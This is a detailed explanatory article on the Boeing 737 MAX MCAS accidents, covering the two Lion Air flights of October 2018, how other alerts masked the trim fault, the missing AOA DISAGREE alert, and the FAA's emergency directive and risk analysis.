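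The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking every accompanying alert into account, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as assumed. It recommended the same for all other US-certified airliners, and a notice to foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. In the last two recommendations, it asked the FAA to set standards for systems that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and then to require their installation. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews had experienced.

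The following month, the Joint Authorities panel went further, recommending that the FAA base pilot response times on scientific studies and require manufacturers to justify the time they assume for each failure. It wanted test pilots to wait that long before recovering. It also wanted tests in which pilots depart from the assumptions, for example by failing to trim out a fault. The panel recommended that the FAA re-examine every hazard rated "major" that depends on crew action, in case it could be catastrophic.

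Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with regulations, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* confirms that the four-second assumption matched accepted FAA standards. The House committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months showed that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

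Compliance is only a partial defence for Boeing, because the Joint Authorities panel found that the company's own instructions for safe design told engineers to eliminate a hazard, or reduce it through design features and warnings, before relying on the pilot. With MCAS, Boeing relied on the pilot without first taking those steps. The FAA conceded some of the criticism of the paperwork. According to the House committee, a draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment.

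Congress acted on several of these points in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act directed the FAA to require "realistic pilot response times" in safety assessments of significant changes to existing airliners. Manufacturers must also update an assessment after any further significant design change and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. Separate disclosure rules cover systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

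In August 2024, the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, a revision that the Joint Authorities panel had urged it to speed up. The rule gives hazardous failures their own category in the regulations and tightens the treatment of hidden faults. Neither the Act nor the rule sets a specific pilot response time, and it is uncertain how far measured response times had replaced the old three-second guidance by 2026.

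## Lion Air, October 2018: the same fault on two flights

The Lion Air aircraft that crashed on the morning of 29 October 2018 had flown with the same fault the night before. On both flights the left angle-of-attack vane read about 21 degrees too high, the captain's stick shaker went off at liftoff, and MCAS began trimming nose-down after each crew retracted the flaps. The first crew landed at its destination after 96 minutes, but the second lost control eleven minutes after takeoff.

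The two flights had the same aircraft, fault and means of override, so they form a rough experiment in how different crews used that override. The experiment is rough because there were only two flights and the crews' circumstances differed in several ways.

### Where the 21 degrees came from

The trouble began with an earlier left AOA sensor, which, according to KNKT, had a wiring fault that came and went with temperature. From 26 October, warning flags repeatedly replaced the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. Engineers in Manado and Denpasar reset the systems and released the aircraft after the systems passed tests, but the flags came back.

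On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor when a spare arrived in the evening. The flags disappeared, but the spare had a constant error of about 21 degrees. The aircraft's computers had detected the old sensor's failure, marked its data invalid and blanked the displays. The new sensor sent a steady signal that looked valid, so the computers used it.

The spare sensor had come off another airline's 737 in 2017. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had replaced its worn vane and recalibrated it. The sensor contains two resolvers, devices that turn the vane's angle into electrical signals. Xtra checked them with an instrument that had a switch for showing either the true angle or the angle relative to an arbitrary starting point. In December 2018, investigators showed that with the switch set to "relative", a technician could build the same error into both resolvers without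 noticing, and the sensor would still pass every test required before it went back into service. They demonstrated this with an error of 25 degrees, but it could have been almost any size.

Xtra had no written instructions for the switch, and the FAA's local office had accepted the instrument without them. Searchers found no piece of the sensor in the wreckage, so this is an inference. KNKT considers it the most likely explanation because the error was there from the first takeoff roll after installation, as soon as air flowed over the vane.

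A test after installation should have caught the error. The engineer in Denpasar did not have the recommended test fixture and used an approved alternative, moving the vane to its centre and its two stops and reading the angles from a computer. Boeing and the NTSB later tried this method on a sensor with a deliberate error of about 33 degrees. With the vane centred, the computer showed −31.9 degrees, far outside the tolerance of 5 degrees.

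The engineer reported a satisfactory result but did not write down the readings, although company procedure required it. The engineer gave investigators photographs as evidence, but those of the test computer showed a different aircraft, and the clock in a picture of the captain's display showed a time before the spare had arrived. KNKT concluded that it could not establish whether the engineer had done the test properly.

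### Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October

Lion Air Flight 043 left Denpasar at about 22:20 local time with 182 passengers. A third pilot, an off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX, sat in the cockpit's spare seat. Before departure, the captain had discussed the earlier faults with the engineer, and he mentioned the new AOA sensor in his crew briefing.

When the stick shaker went off, the captain held the nose at 15 degrees and kept takeoff thrust. He soon gave control to the first officer, then compared both pilots' displays with the standby instruments and found that his own were wrong. KNKT thinks the quick handover may show that he was already thinking about the replaced sensor.

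The captain was reaching for the checklists when the third pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to pitch up, and when the first officer replied that the column was heavy, the captain told him to retrim. The captain then noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. By the captain's account, this had happened three times when the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that this was a runaway stabilizer and moved the cutout switches about eight minutes after takeoff. By then, MCAS had activated 12 times in the 3 minutes 40 seconds since its first command.

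A few minutes later he switched electric trim back on. The nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he switched electric trim off again, and the crew used the trim wheel for the rest of the flight. He did not know that MCAS existed, but he had confirmed that the fault was still there and that switching off electric trim stopped the problem.

Early press reports gave most of the credit to the third pilot. In March 2019, the Los Angeles Times (2019), citing unnamed sources, reported that this pilot had told the crew to cut power to the trim motor. Two days later, Creedy (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators had confirmed a third pilot was on board. According to KNKT's final report, published seven months later, the third pilot noticed the dive, but the captain identified the runaway trim and decided to use the cutout switches. The final report is the better source because KNKT had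 the flight data and the crew's recollections. The third pilot's warning about the dive still mattered, because it came when the captain was looking down.

The third pilot also asked whether they should go back to Denpasar. The captain decided to continue because the aircraft was controllable, the weather was good and none of his three checklists included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. He had the third pilot monitor the flight path, listen to the radio, make sure nobody skipped a checklist item and work out approach speeds. KNKT calls the decision to continue "highly unusual". Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018 list 27 flights on which a 737's stick shaker activated, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination.

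### What the log left out

After landing, the captain told the engineer in Jakarta about the problem and made an entry in the maintenance log. He listed two messages, one warning that the pilots' airspeed readings disagreed and the other that their altitude readings disagreed, and a warning light for the elevator feel system. He did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer, the cutout switches or more than an hour of trimming by hand. He left out the stick shaker because he thought the airspeed problem had caused it. Someone had also moved the cutout switches back to normal after landing, which removed another clue.

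The engineer worked on the problems described in the log, flushing the lines that carry air pressure to the captain's instruments and cleaning an electrical connector on the elevator feel computer, then ran tests and released the aircraft at 02:30. The engineer skipped a required leak test, but it would not have found the fault. Neither procedure for the two disagreement messages included checking the AOA reading.

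The captain recorded one important clue elsewhere, in a report to the airline's safety department. He wrote that the speed trim was "running to the wrong direction" and attributed this to the difference in airspeed readings. He filed the report outside office hours, and the department acknowledged it at about 08:30, two hours after the crash. He also sent the same text to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia and took it for an everyday defect. According to KNKT, the captain's flight met the definition of a serious incident, which Indonesian law required KNKT to investigate.

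It is hard to know how much a full log entry would have helped. It would have given the engineer reason to look beyond the airspeed and altitude systems, and the next crew could have read that the cutout switches had worked. But the cockpit recording from Flight 610 contains no discussion of any problem on the previous flight. Before takeoff, the pilots discussed only a faulty radio direction finder, whose repair the airline had postponed.

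### Flight 610: 21 corrections

The captain of Flight 610 was 31 and had flown 5,176 hours on 737s. The first officer was 41 and had flown 4,286. The captain had told his colleague that he had flu, and the first officer had received a call at 4 a.m. that day assigning him to the flight, which was not on his original schedule.

The aircraft took off at 06:20 local time, or 23:20 UTC, the time zone used in KNKT's timeline. Within a minute and a half, before MCAS had acted, the first officer told air traffic control that they had a flight control problem.

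The flaps finished retracting at 23:22:33, and the first automatic command moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed nose-up. With the flaps out, MCAS stayed inactive for more than two and a half minutes. The recorder shows other automatic nose-down movements in this period. Most lasted one or two seconds, and they were presumably ordinary speed trim.

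The pilots then retracted the flaps again. The cockpit recording has no discussion of this, and nothing suggests that either pilot had connected the flaps with the trim. Leaving the flaps out would have been a fourth way to stop MCAS, besides the three that KNKT lists. In December 2018, investigators reproduced the same sensor fault in Boeing's engineering simulator, and crews told to leave the flaps at the takeoff setting had no significant trouble flying back to Jakarta. But a pilot would have had to know how MCAS worked to choose this on purpose.

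MCAS started again at 23:25:27. Over the next 5 minutes 21 seconds it activated 21 times, or about once every 15 seconds. The captain usually interrupted it within two to seven seconds by pressing a thumb switch, then held the switch for a few more seconds to bring the nose back up. After his corrections the trim was mostly between 5 and 6.3 units. It was below 5 only twice, at 4.5 and 4.8, both in his last minute at the controls. The altitude kept varying around 5,000 feet, but he had control of the aircraft.

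He never identified the movements as a runaway stabilizer. KNKT points out that in a typical runaway the stabilizer moves continuously, while these movements came in bursts and stopped whenever the pilot trimmed the other way.

Meanwhile, the first officer was busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain had first asked for its memorised steps at 23:21:37, and the first officer did not find the right page until 23:25:17. The previous crew had identified the runaway and stopped it in the same amount of time. One step in the checklist required the aircraft to be in trim and stable, which was impossible while MCAS kept activating.

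At 23:28:18 the captain sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger, and soon afterwards asked someone to look at what was happening. He never told the first officer that he had to trim nose-up every few seconds. KNKT could not determine why. He may not have realised how much he was trimming, may have been too busy to say so, or may have assumed any pilot would do the same on feeling a heavy column.

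### The last minute

At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control for a while. The first officer pressed the thumb switch for three seconds and said, "I have control." The trim was then at 5.4 units. MCAS activated five more times:

| Start of MCAS command (UTC) | Length | Trim afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second, to 3.5 units | – |
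| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 1 second, then 4 seconds, to 3.4 units | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds, still 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds | 93 pounds |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording stopped | – | – | – |

Over the first four activations, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. He pulled harder on the control column each time, and by the third activation the force exceeded the 75-pound certification limit. After the first activation, about 10 seconds of trimming at the thumb switches' usual rate would have returned the stabilizer to its earlier position. By the fourth, he would have needed about 25 seconds, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

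The captain was on the radio for much of this time. He told the controller that he could not determine the aircraft's altitude and asked for 3,000 feet of clear airspace above and below. When the first officer exclaimed for the second time that the aircraft was flying down, the captain replied that it was OK, and the recording ended 18 seconds later.

The investigators also repeated this sequence in the simulator. They could control the aircraft as long as they countered MCAS with the thumb switches. If they made only short corrections, as the first officer had, they could not hold altitude with the column. After two full MCAS commands with no correction, one participant described the column as "too heavy".

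### Why only one crew reached the cutout switches

The first officer's thumb switches moved the stabilizer just as well as the captain's, but he did not know that he had to keep pressing them. The captain had either learned this during the previous five minutes or was doing it out of habit, and he did not tell the first officer.

For more than five minutes, the captain did roughly what Boeing's safety assessment expected of a pilot. Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, he trimmed away most of the force, but this brought him no closer to ending the problem. His corrections stopped when he handed control to the first officer, a routine change of pilot, so the first officer's failure is only part of the explanation. On the previous flight, the first officer had also found the column too heavy, but his captain was free to watch the stabilizer and work out what was happening.

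That division of work may be the most important difference between the flights. On Flight 043, the captain handed over control early and had a third pilot watching. On Flight 610, the captain was flying and the first officer was reading, so neither was free to study the trim. The captain had tried to hand over control at 23:22:14, before the first MCAS command, but the first officer told him to stand by. When the captain later handed over control, he turned to the radio.

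The captain of Flight 043 also knew about the new sensor before takeoff, which KNKT thinks helped him identify the problem. Soon after MCAS began to act, he declared an urgent situation to air traffic control. The Flight 610 crew never did, and the controller gave them eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem. Two flights are too few to show which of these differences decided the outcome.

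### KNKT's nine contributing factors

KNKT's final report names nine contributing factors. It lists them in chronological order and states that the order does not indicate how much each one contributed:

1. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.
2. Because of those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the other effects in the cockpit, Boeing considered a single sensor acceptable for MCAS. The design met all certification requirements.
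3. MCAS relied on one AOA sensor and was therefore vulnerable to its errors.
4. Manuals and training contained no guidance on MCAS and too little on the use of trim.
5. Boeing had not correctly enabled an alert for disagreement between the two AOA vanes, so neither the pilots nor the engineers saw it.
6. The replacement sensor had the wrong calibration after its earlier repair, and the repair shop did not notice.
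7. KNKT could not determine that the engineer in Denpasar had tested the sensor properly, and the error went undetected.
8. The maintenance log did not mention the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer checklist.
9. The Flight 610 crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls together. The situation was difficult, and weaknesses in manual flying, use of checklists and communication that instructors had noted in training appeared again.

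Five of the nine contributing factors concern the aircraft's design, certification and documentation, three concern maintenance and reporting, and one concerns the crew. These numbers are a poor guide to each group's importance, since the first three factors describe different parts of one mistake. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), a summary for Cranfield University, describes Boeing as the catalyst and says the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. That goes a little further than KNKT, which defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

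The maintenance failures explain why this aircraft crashed when it did. If the angle-of-attack sensor had been calibrated correctly, or a test had caught the error, MCAS would not have acted on a false reading. But neither would have protected any other MAX whose sensor failed, and the Ethiopian aircraft's left sensor began to give false readings five months later.

There is substantial evidence about the crew, nearly all of it from KNKT. The NTSB said its 2019 recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. Instructors had repeatedly noted that the first officer had difficulty with manual flying, and in 2018 one told him to improve his awareness of the situation. They had also told the captain to work on teamwork and communication. Lion Air responded to such weaknesses with extra briefings or practice, which KNKT judged ineffective. But both men held valid licences and had passed their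 latest checks, so Boeing had to design the aircraft for pilots like them. KNKT recommended that Boeing build in a larger tolerance so that a wider range of qualified pilots could cope.

Lion Air had no rule that a pilot handing over control must describe how the aircraft was handling, and Indonesian regulations did not require one. In October 2019, shortly before KNKT published its report, the airline issued a more detailed handover procedure and Indonesia's aviation regulator issued a safety circular on the subject.

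## How other warnings hid the trim movement

The crew of Flight 610 had been dealing with alerts for two minutes when MCAS first moved the stabilizer. The stick shaker had been on since liftoff, the pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes, and the captain had called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The false AOA reading had caused all of this before it triggered MCAS. The pilots already had a correct explanation for their trouble, that some of their instruments were wrong, but it gave them no reason to watch the stabilizer.

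### From one vane to five alerts

Each AOA sensor sends one signal to the stall-warning computer on its side of the aircraft and another to the computer that works out airspeed and altitude. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had the same error in both signals, so both computers used the wrong angle of attack.

The stall-warning computer runs the stick shaker. The left vane was reading too high, so the captain's shaker started although the aircraft was not about to stall. The first officer could feel it too, through the link between the columns. The same computer calculates the speed at which the shaker starts, and the display marks all speeds below it with a red and black bar. On the captain's display, the top of this bar rose to about 285 knots. Twenty seconds later it met the bar that marks excessive speed, so no speed on the scale looked safe. The first officer's display,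 which used the right vane, showed no minimum-speed bar and put the upper limit at about 340 knots.

The other computer uses the AOA when it converts air pressure into speed and altitude. According to KNKT, the captain's readings on Flight 610 were about 10 to 15 knots and 200 to 500 feet lower than the first officer's. The false AOA also switched on elevator feel shift, a function that changes the force on the column at high AOA. If this function runs for more than 30 seconds, a warning light comes on.

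| Alert | What the pilots saw, felt or heard | What it called for |
|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker | Loud rattling in both columns | Lowering the nose, if the stall warning is real |
| IAS DISAGREE | A message on both displays when the airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for 5 seconds | The Airspeed Unreliable checklist |
| ALT DISAGREE | A message on both displays when the altitudes differ by more than 200 feet for 5 seconds | The ALT Disagree checklist |
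| FEEL DIFF PRESS | A light on the overhead panel, along with the master caution light | The checklist of the same name |
| Minimum-speed bar | A bar far too high on the captain's speed scale, and a spoken "airspeed low" | No checklist of its own; Airspeed Unreliable notes that the spoken alert may be false |

Some alerts contradicted the displays or each other. The "airspeed low" warning sounded while the captain's own display showed 306 knots. In the final dive, the crew had a real overspeed warning and a false stall warning at the same time. The first officer also twice reported an autobrake light that had nothing to do with the angle of attack. It probably came on because the wheels had briefly touched the runway again after liftoff.

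### Checklists for everything except the stabilizer

None of the checklists in the table dealt with a stabilizer that moved by itself. The Runaway Stabilizer checklist did, but no light or message directed crews to it, so pilots had to recognise the problem themselves.

The cockpit had a light that warned of a failure in the Speed Trim System, which included MCAS. An engineer recorded the light in the maintenance log on 27 October, when the aircraft still had its old AOA sensor and the computers were rejecting that sensor's signal. KNKT records no such light on the two flights with the replacement sensor, whose false signal the computers accepted as valid.

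The Airspeed Unreliable checklist was a reasonable response to what the crew could see, but it was unlikely to lead them to the real problem. Its memorised steps are to turn off the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight directors (the guidance bars on each pilot's display), then set a known pitch and engine power. Turning off the autopilot makes sense when its data may be wrong, but it also meets one of the two conditions that MCAS needed. On Flight 043, the first officer engaged the autopilot for about a minute, and the repeated nose-down trim began after it disconnected.

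MCAS also required the flaps to be up. The training manual's procedure was to leave the flaps where they were until the pilots had set the pitch and power and the aircraft was stable. The Flight 610 crew retracted the flaps without doing the memorised steps. Following the manual would at least have delayed MCAS, though the Flight 043 crew completed the steps and still encountered it once the flaps were up.

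The crew might not have identified the bad display even if they had completed the checklist. The checklist has pilots compare each airspeed reading with a table and distrust any that is more than 20 knots out. KNKT notes that the two pilots' readings differed by only about 15 knots. That was enough to trigger the IAS DISAGREE message, but the captain's faulty reading could still have passed the test.

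The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. The altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's transponder, so it was no more reliable than the figures in the cockpit. The speed was a radar estimate of speed over the ground. Investigators who later recreated the flight in a simulator worried that hearing an altitude from a controller could give a crew false confidence in a bad altimeter. They suggested that controllers begin the answer with "Your aircraft is reporting".

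The first officer also came close to the right checklist. While searching the handbook, he read out "flight control low pressure" and "nine point eight", apparently a page number in section 9, which covered flight controls and included the Runaway Stabilizer checklist. When he mentioned the feel pressure light, the captain redirected him to Airspeed Unreliable, which was in section 10. Neither pilot was looking for a trim fault, so the first officer might well have passed over the Runaway Stabilizer checklist anyway.

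According to the handbook, troubleshooting beyond the published steps could make a failure worse, and crews should try it only if completing a checklist left them in an unacceptable situation. That is sound advice for most faults, but the Flight 610 crew never finished their checklist.

### Why it did not look like a runaway

Pilots had learned to expect a runaway stabilizer to move continuously, as the checklist described. KNKT points out that MCAS instead moved the stabilizer in limited bursts, stopped when pilots used the thumb switches, and paused for five seconds after each correction.

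These differences made the captain's corrections misleading. Whenever he pressed the switch, the nose-down trim stopped and the stabilizer moved the way he wanted, as it would in an aircraft with no fault. His corrections also cut the bursts short, so the movement looked less like a runaway the better he countered it.

Pilots were also used to seeing the trim wheel turn at that stage of a flight, because the Speed Trim System works most often during takeoff and climb. MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than speed trim does with the flaps up. But in Boeing's engineering simulator, investigators observed that it moved the stabilizer at the same rate as speed trim does with the flaps down, and in a similar way, so even the faster movement was not new to pilots.

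An attentive pilot could have noticed that the trim was running in the wrong direction, as the captain of Flight 043 did. He attributed it to the difference between the airspeed readings, which was plausible because speed trim depends on airspeed. In fact, the false angle-of-attack (AOA) reading had caused both the airspeed difference and the trim movement.

The feel pressure light may have misled crews in a similar way. A pilot who felt an unusually heavy column and saw a warning about the system that generates column force could easily have blamed that system for the heaviness. Most of the heaviness came from the mistrim. KNKT does not say that either crew made this mistake.

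The disabled column cutout added to the confusion for pilots who knew the 737 NG. In November 2018, Lemme wrote on Satcom Guru that a pilot would be surprised twice, first when the stabilizer moved without a command and then when pulling back failed to stop it. He thought the combination of MCAS and the other alerts "may be overwhelming". He was working from unofficial information, but KNKT later agreed that the alerts had hindered the crew.

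### The AOA DISAGREE alert

The aircraft should have had an alert, AOA DISAGREE, that pointed to the source of the trouble. The message appears on both pilots' displays when readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds in flight. Boeing introduced it on the 737 NG in 2006 at customers' request, fitted it to every new NG from then on, and intended it to be standard on the MAX as well.

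Another company wrote the display software and delivered a version that linked the alert to a separate, optional AOA gauge. Only about 20 percent of airlines had chosen the gauge, so the alert could not appear on the other airlines' aircraft, including Lion Air's. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this during certification.

Boeing found the error in 2017, within months of the first MAX deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to fix the error in a software update due in the third quarter of 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing safety review board reached the same conclusion, although the company brought the update forward. Boeing held that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude, pitch and engine power, and that AOA DISAGREE only adds supplementary information. The checklist for the alert gave the crew no action to take, only a note that their airspeed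 and altitude readings might be wrong and that the other two disagreement messages might appear.

For a crew that had never heard of MCAS, the alert would have linked the stick shaker, the speeds and the altitudes to one cause. That could have saved time and made it easier to dismiss the stall warning. But the message does not identify which vane is wrong, and the manuals did not connect a faulty vane with the stabilizer. Flight 043 suggests that the alert might have helped only so much. Its captain knew about the new AOA sensor and soon distrusted his own display, yet took more than three minutes to recognise a runaway stabilizer.

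The missing AOA DISAGREE alert may also have misled pilots. KNKT points out that pilots trained on earlier 737s would have expected to see the alert if the vanes differed, and did not know that it was inactive on their aircraft. They could reasonably have taken its absence as evidence that the vanes agreed.

The AOA DISAGREE alert would probably have helped most on the ground between the two flights. KNKT thinks the Flight 043 captain would most likely have logged it, as he did the other messages. The repair procedure for AOA DISAGREE, unlike those for the airspeed and altitude messages, required an engineer to check the values from the vanes, which would have exposed the error. Boeing's argument that pilots did not need the alert to fly the aircraft doesn't address its use in maintenance.

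### Were the remaining cues enough?

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots noticing the change in flight path and the unexpected turning of the trim wheel. Pilots would also feel the column grow heavier. These cues were present on both Lion Air flights, and the Flight 043 crew eventually used them to find the right checklist. When investigators recreated similar conditions in the simulator, the runaway stabilizer procedure solved the problem.

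The simulator flights and Flight 043 are good evidence that a crew could recover, but weaker evidence that an ordinary crew would work out what was wrong, because the simulator pilots had instructions to use the recovery procedure and Flight 043 had a third pilot in the cockpit.

KNKT argues that the crews were reacting to the heavy column, not to MCAS itself. Pilots respond to a heavy column by pulling and then trimming, as the Flight 610 captain did repeatedly. But the column feels much the same whatever has put the aircraft out of trim, so to identify a runaway he also had to notice that the stabilizer was moving when nobody had commanded it. The trim wheel would have shown him this, but KNKT thinks the stick shaker could have drowned out its sound. The published excerpts from the cockpit recording mention the sound of the wheel only twice, although it must have turned dozens of times.

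High workload also made the trim movement harder to notice. KNKT looked for typical signs of overload, such as dropped tasks, poorer performance and less talking, and found them in the captain. He gave short answers, drifted from his assigned heading and altitude, and did not manage speed and thrust or call for the flaps at the right time. The simulator pilots found the radio calls distracting and had trouble getting through the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. The captain of Flight 043, whose crew survived, described feeling panic and said the noise of the stick shaker made it hard to communicate.

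The crew's own weaknesses helped hide the trim movement. KNKT considered the workload high but manageable before MCAS began, and the first officer's unfamiliarity with the checklist took time he could have spent watching the flight. After MCAS began, though, the captain had to keep correcting the trim while the alerts continued. Neither pilot had much attention left for the trim wheel, which normally often turned by itself.

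The FAA's 2020 rule treated the alerts as part of the hazard. It defined the unsafe condition as repeated nose-down trim from a single false AOA reading "in combination with multiple flight deck effects". It also required a working AOA DISAGREE alert.

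## The FAA's emergency directive of November 2018

On 4 November 2018, six days after the Lion Air crash, KNKT shared its first analysis of the flight data with the FAA. The FAA and Boeing recognised the stabilizer movements as repeated MCAS activation. The next day the FAA made a preliminary risk assessment and decided it had to act urgently. Boeing sent MAX operators a bulletin on 6 November, and on 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to add new instructions to the flight manual.

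Neither document changed the aircraft. MCAS could still act on readings from one faulty vane, and the FAA relied on pilots to recognise the fault and stop it with the existing Runaway Stabilizer checklist.

### What the two documents told pilots

In *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018), the FAA told crews to follow the Runaway Stabilizer checklist if the stabilizer moved without a command and any one of nine symptoms was also present. The symptoms were a stick shaker on one side, a minimum-speed bar on one side, growing nose-down forces on the column, disagreement messages for airspeed, altitude or angle of attack, the FEEL DIFF PRESS light, an autopilot that disconnected, and an autopilot that would not engage.

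The FAA's directive was a real improvement for pilots because it connected the alerts with the stabilizer. On the Lion Air flights, the same alerts had pointed to other checklists. But a pilot still had to notice that the trim was moving, and one of the symptoms was hard to judge by feel because both columns shake when either stick shaker runs.

Neither the FAA nor Boeing used the name MCAS. The FAA referred to a "Flight Control Computer command of pitch trim to improve longitudinal handling characteristics". According to Fortune (2020), news reports widely identified the system within days, so pilots who followed the news could learn what it was called. Boeing's *Flight Crew Operations Manual Bulletin* (2018) gave a fuller description of how the fault behaved than the text that the FAA ordered into the flight manual:

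| What a pilot needed to know | Boeing's bulletin | The FAA's manual text |
|---|---|---|
| The name MCAS | No | No |
| Nose-down trim comes in bursts of up to 10 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| It may restart 5 seconds after the pilot releases the thumb switches | Yes | No |
| The stabilizer can reach its nose-down limit | Yes | No |
| It happens only with the flaps up | No | No |
| The trim wheel may be too heavy to turn | No | No |

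The missing line about the flaps would have given crews another way to keep MCAS from acting.

Boeing's wording could also mislead. The bulletin's title and opening lines described an AOA failure that could occur "during manual flight only". A vane can fail at any time, and only the MCAS response depends on the autopilot being off. According to the Ethiopian investigators' analysis in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, a pilot might conclude that engaging the autopilot would make the problem go away, and this may be one reason why the captain of Flight 302 kept trying to engage it. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since the autopilot would have kept MCAS inactive for as long as it stayed engaged. The first step of the checklist, however, was to disconnect it.

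### Why the order of the steps mattered

The FAA required crews to move the cutout switches to CUTOUT and make sure they "stay in the CUTOUT position for the remainder of the flight". This ruled out switching electric trim back on to see whether the fault was still there, as the captain of Flight 043 had done. *Boeing Bulletin*, a forum post that transcribes the bulletin, has the same instruction in almost the same words.

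The advice on relieving the control column forces came at the end, in a note under the list of symptoms. The FAA wrote that electric trim "can be used to neutralize control column pitch forces" before the crew moved the cutout switches, and that manual trim "can be used before and after". The note did not make electric trim a required step or include a warning that the manual trim wheel could be very hard to turn at high speed.

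Suppose MCAS has just completed a full low-speed command of 2.5 degrees. If the pilot holds the thumb switch nose-up for about 12.5 seconds, the aircraft is back in trim. One of the pilots then has five seconds to move the cutout switches before MCAS starts again, and after that the crew needs the manual trim wheel only for small adjustments. If the crew moves the cutout switches first, the thumb switches no longer work and the full 2.5 degrees must be corrected with the wheel. According to the Ethiopian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (EAIB, 2022), the wheel needs about 15 turns for each degree, so one pilot would have to crank it nearly 40 times while the other held the nose up against a heavy column. At high speed the wheel might not move at all.

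The thumb switches always stopped MCAS, but they may not stop the motor in many other kinds of runaway, so for those, using the cutout switches first is the better choice. Boeing and the FAA sent pilots to the general checklist, which was designed for faults that behaved differently from MCAS.

The directive's checklist called for the cutout switches "if relaxing the column causes the trim to move". That test makes sense only if pulling back on the column stops the trim, which it did not do during an MCAS command. However, the FAA's added note made clear that crews should use the switches anyway.

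In the FAA's defence, the first step of the same checklist told pilots to control pitch with the column "and main electric trim as required". A pilot who did this thoroughly would have been close to trim before reaching for the cutout switches. Boeing also wrote in the bulletin that the stabilizer could reach its limit unless pilots counteracted the inputs "completely". But with the wording "as required", pilots had to judge for themselves how much trim was enough, and the first officer of Flight 610 had shown that a pilot under pressure could easily stop too early.

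The Ethiopian investigators similarly criticised the note about electric trim, which they also found in Boeing's bulletin, because it matched neither the checklist's steps nor the way pilots had practised them. In training, pilots identified a runaway, moved the switches at once and then trimmed with the wheel. An optional note was unlikely to change that habit in an emergency. The Ethiopian crew moved the switches while the stabilizer was still far too nose-down, and the first officer then could not turn the wheel.

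Boeing had warned of heavy trim wheel forces in its flight crew training manual, which the Ethiopian investigators quote. According to the manual, excessive air loads on the stabilizer "may require effort by both pilots," and in extreme cases the crew might have to relieve those loads before trimming. Including one sentence of this in the bulletin or directive would have given pilots a reason to use electric trim first. Boeing revised the checklist in 2020.

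### The crew that landed safely

The FAA later said it thought the existing checklist would be enough because flight data showed that the crew of Flight 043 had used the cutout switches and landed safely. From this it concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness could sort out the failure scenario" and deal with it using existing procedures. By that reasoning, crews that had read the directive should do better.

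An off-duty pilot was sitting in the cockpit's spare seat on Flight 043, so the crew was not an average one. The flight data recorder could not have shown this, because it records control positions and instrument readings, not how many people are present. It is unclear whether the FAA knew about the third pilot in November 2018, since the press reported the pilot's presence only in March 2019, after the second crash. But when the FAA set out the inference in an explanation published in November 2020, it did not mention the third pilot's role, which KNKT had described a year earlier.

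The third pilot's presence does not completely refute the inference, because KNKT credited the captain with the diagnosis. But no one can know what would have happened without the third pilot's warning about the dive, and even with that help, MCAS activated 12 times before the crew cut out the trim.

The other crew's crash was a bigger problem for the FAA's reasoning. Two crews had encountered the fault without knowing about MCAS, and only one had landed safely. One success in two attempts is almost no evidence of how an average crew would do. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1 percent to 99 percent. The FAA based its conclusion on the flight that landed safely and treated the crash as the exception.

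Flight 043 may also have made the trim wheel seem a more reliable fallback than it was, because its crew trimmed by hand for more than an hour. A crew with a larger mistrim at a higher speed would find trimming by hand much harder.

### The December risk estimate

The FAA completed a fuller risk analysis on 3 December 2018, according to FlightGlobal. It used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a standard method for assessing problems in aircraft already in service. The FAA estimated that the MAX would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its expected life if nobody corrected the fault, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). This assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a life of about 45 years, which works out at roughly one crash every three years.

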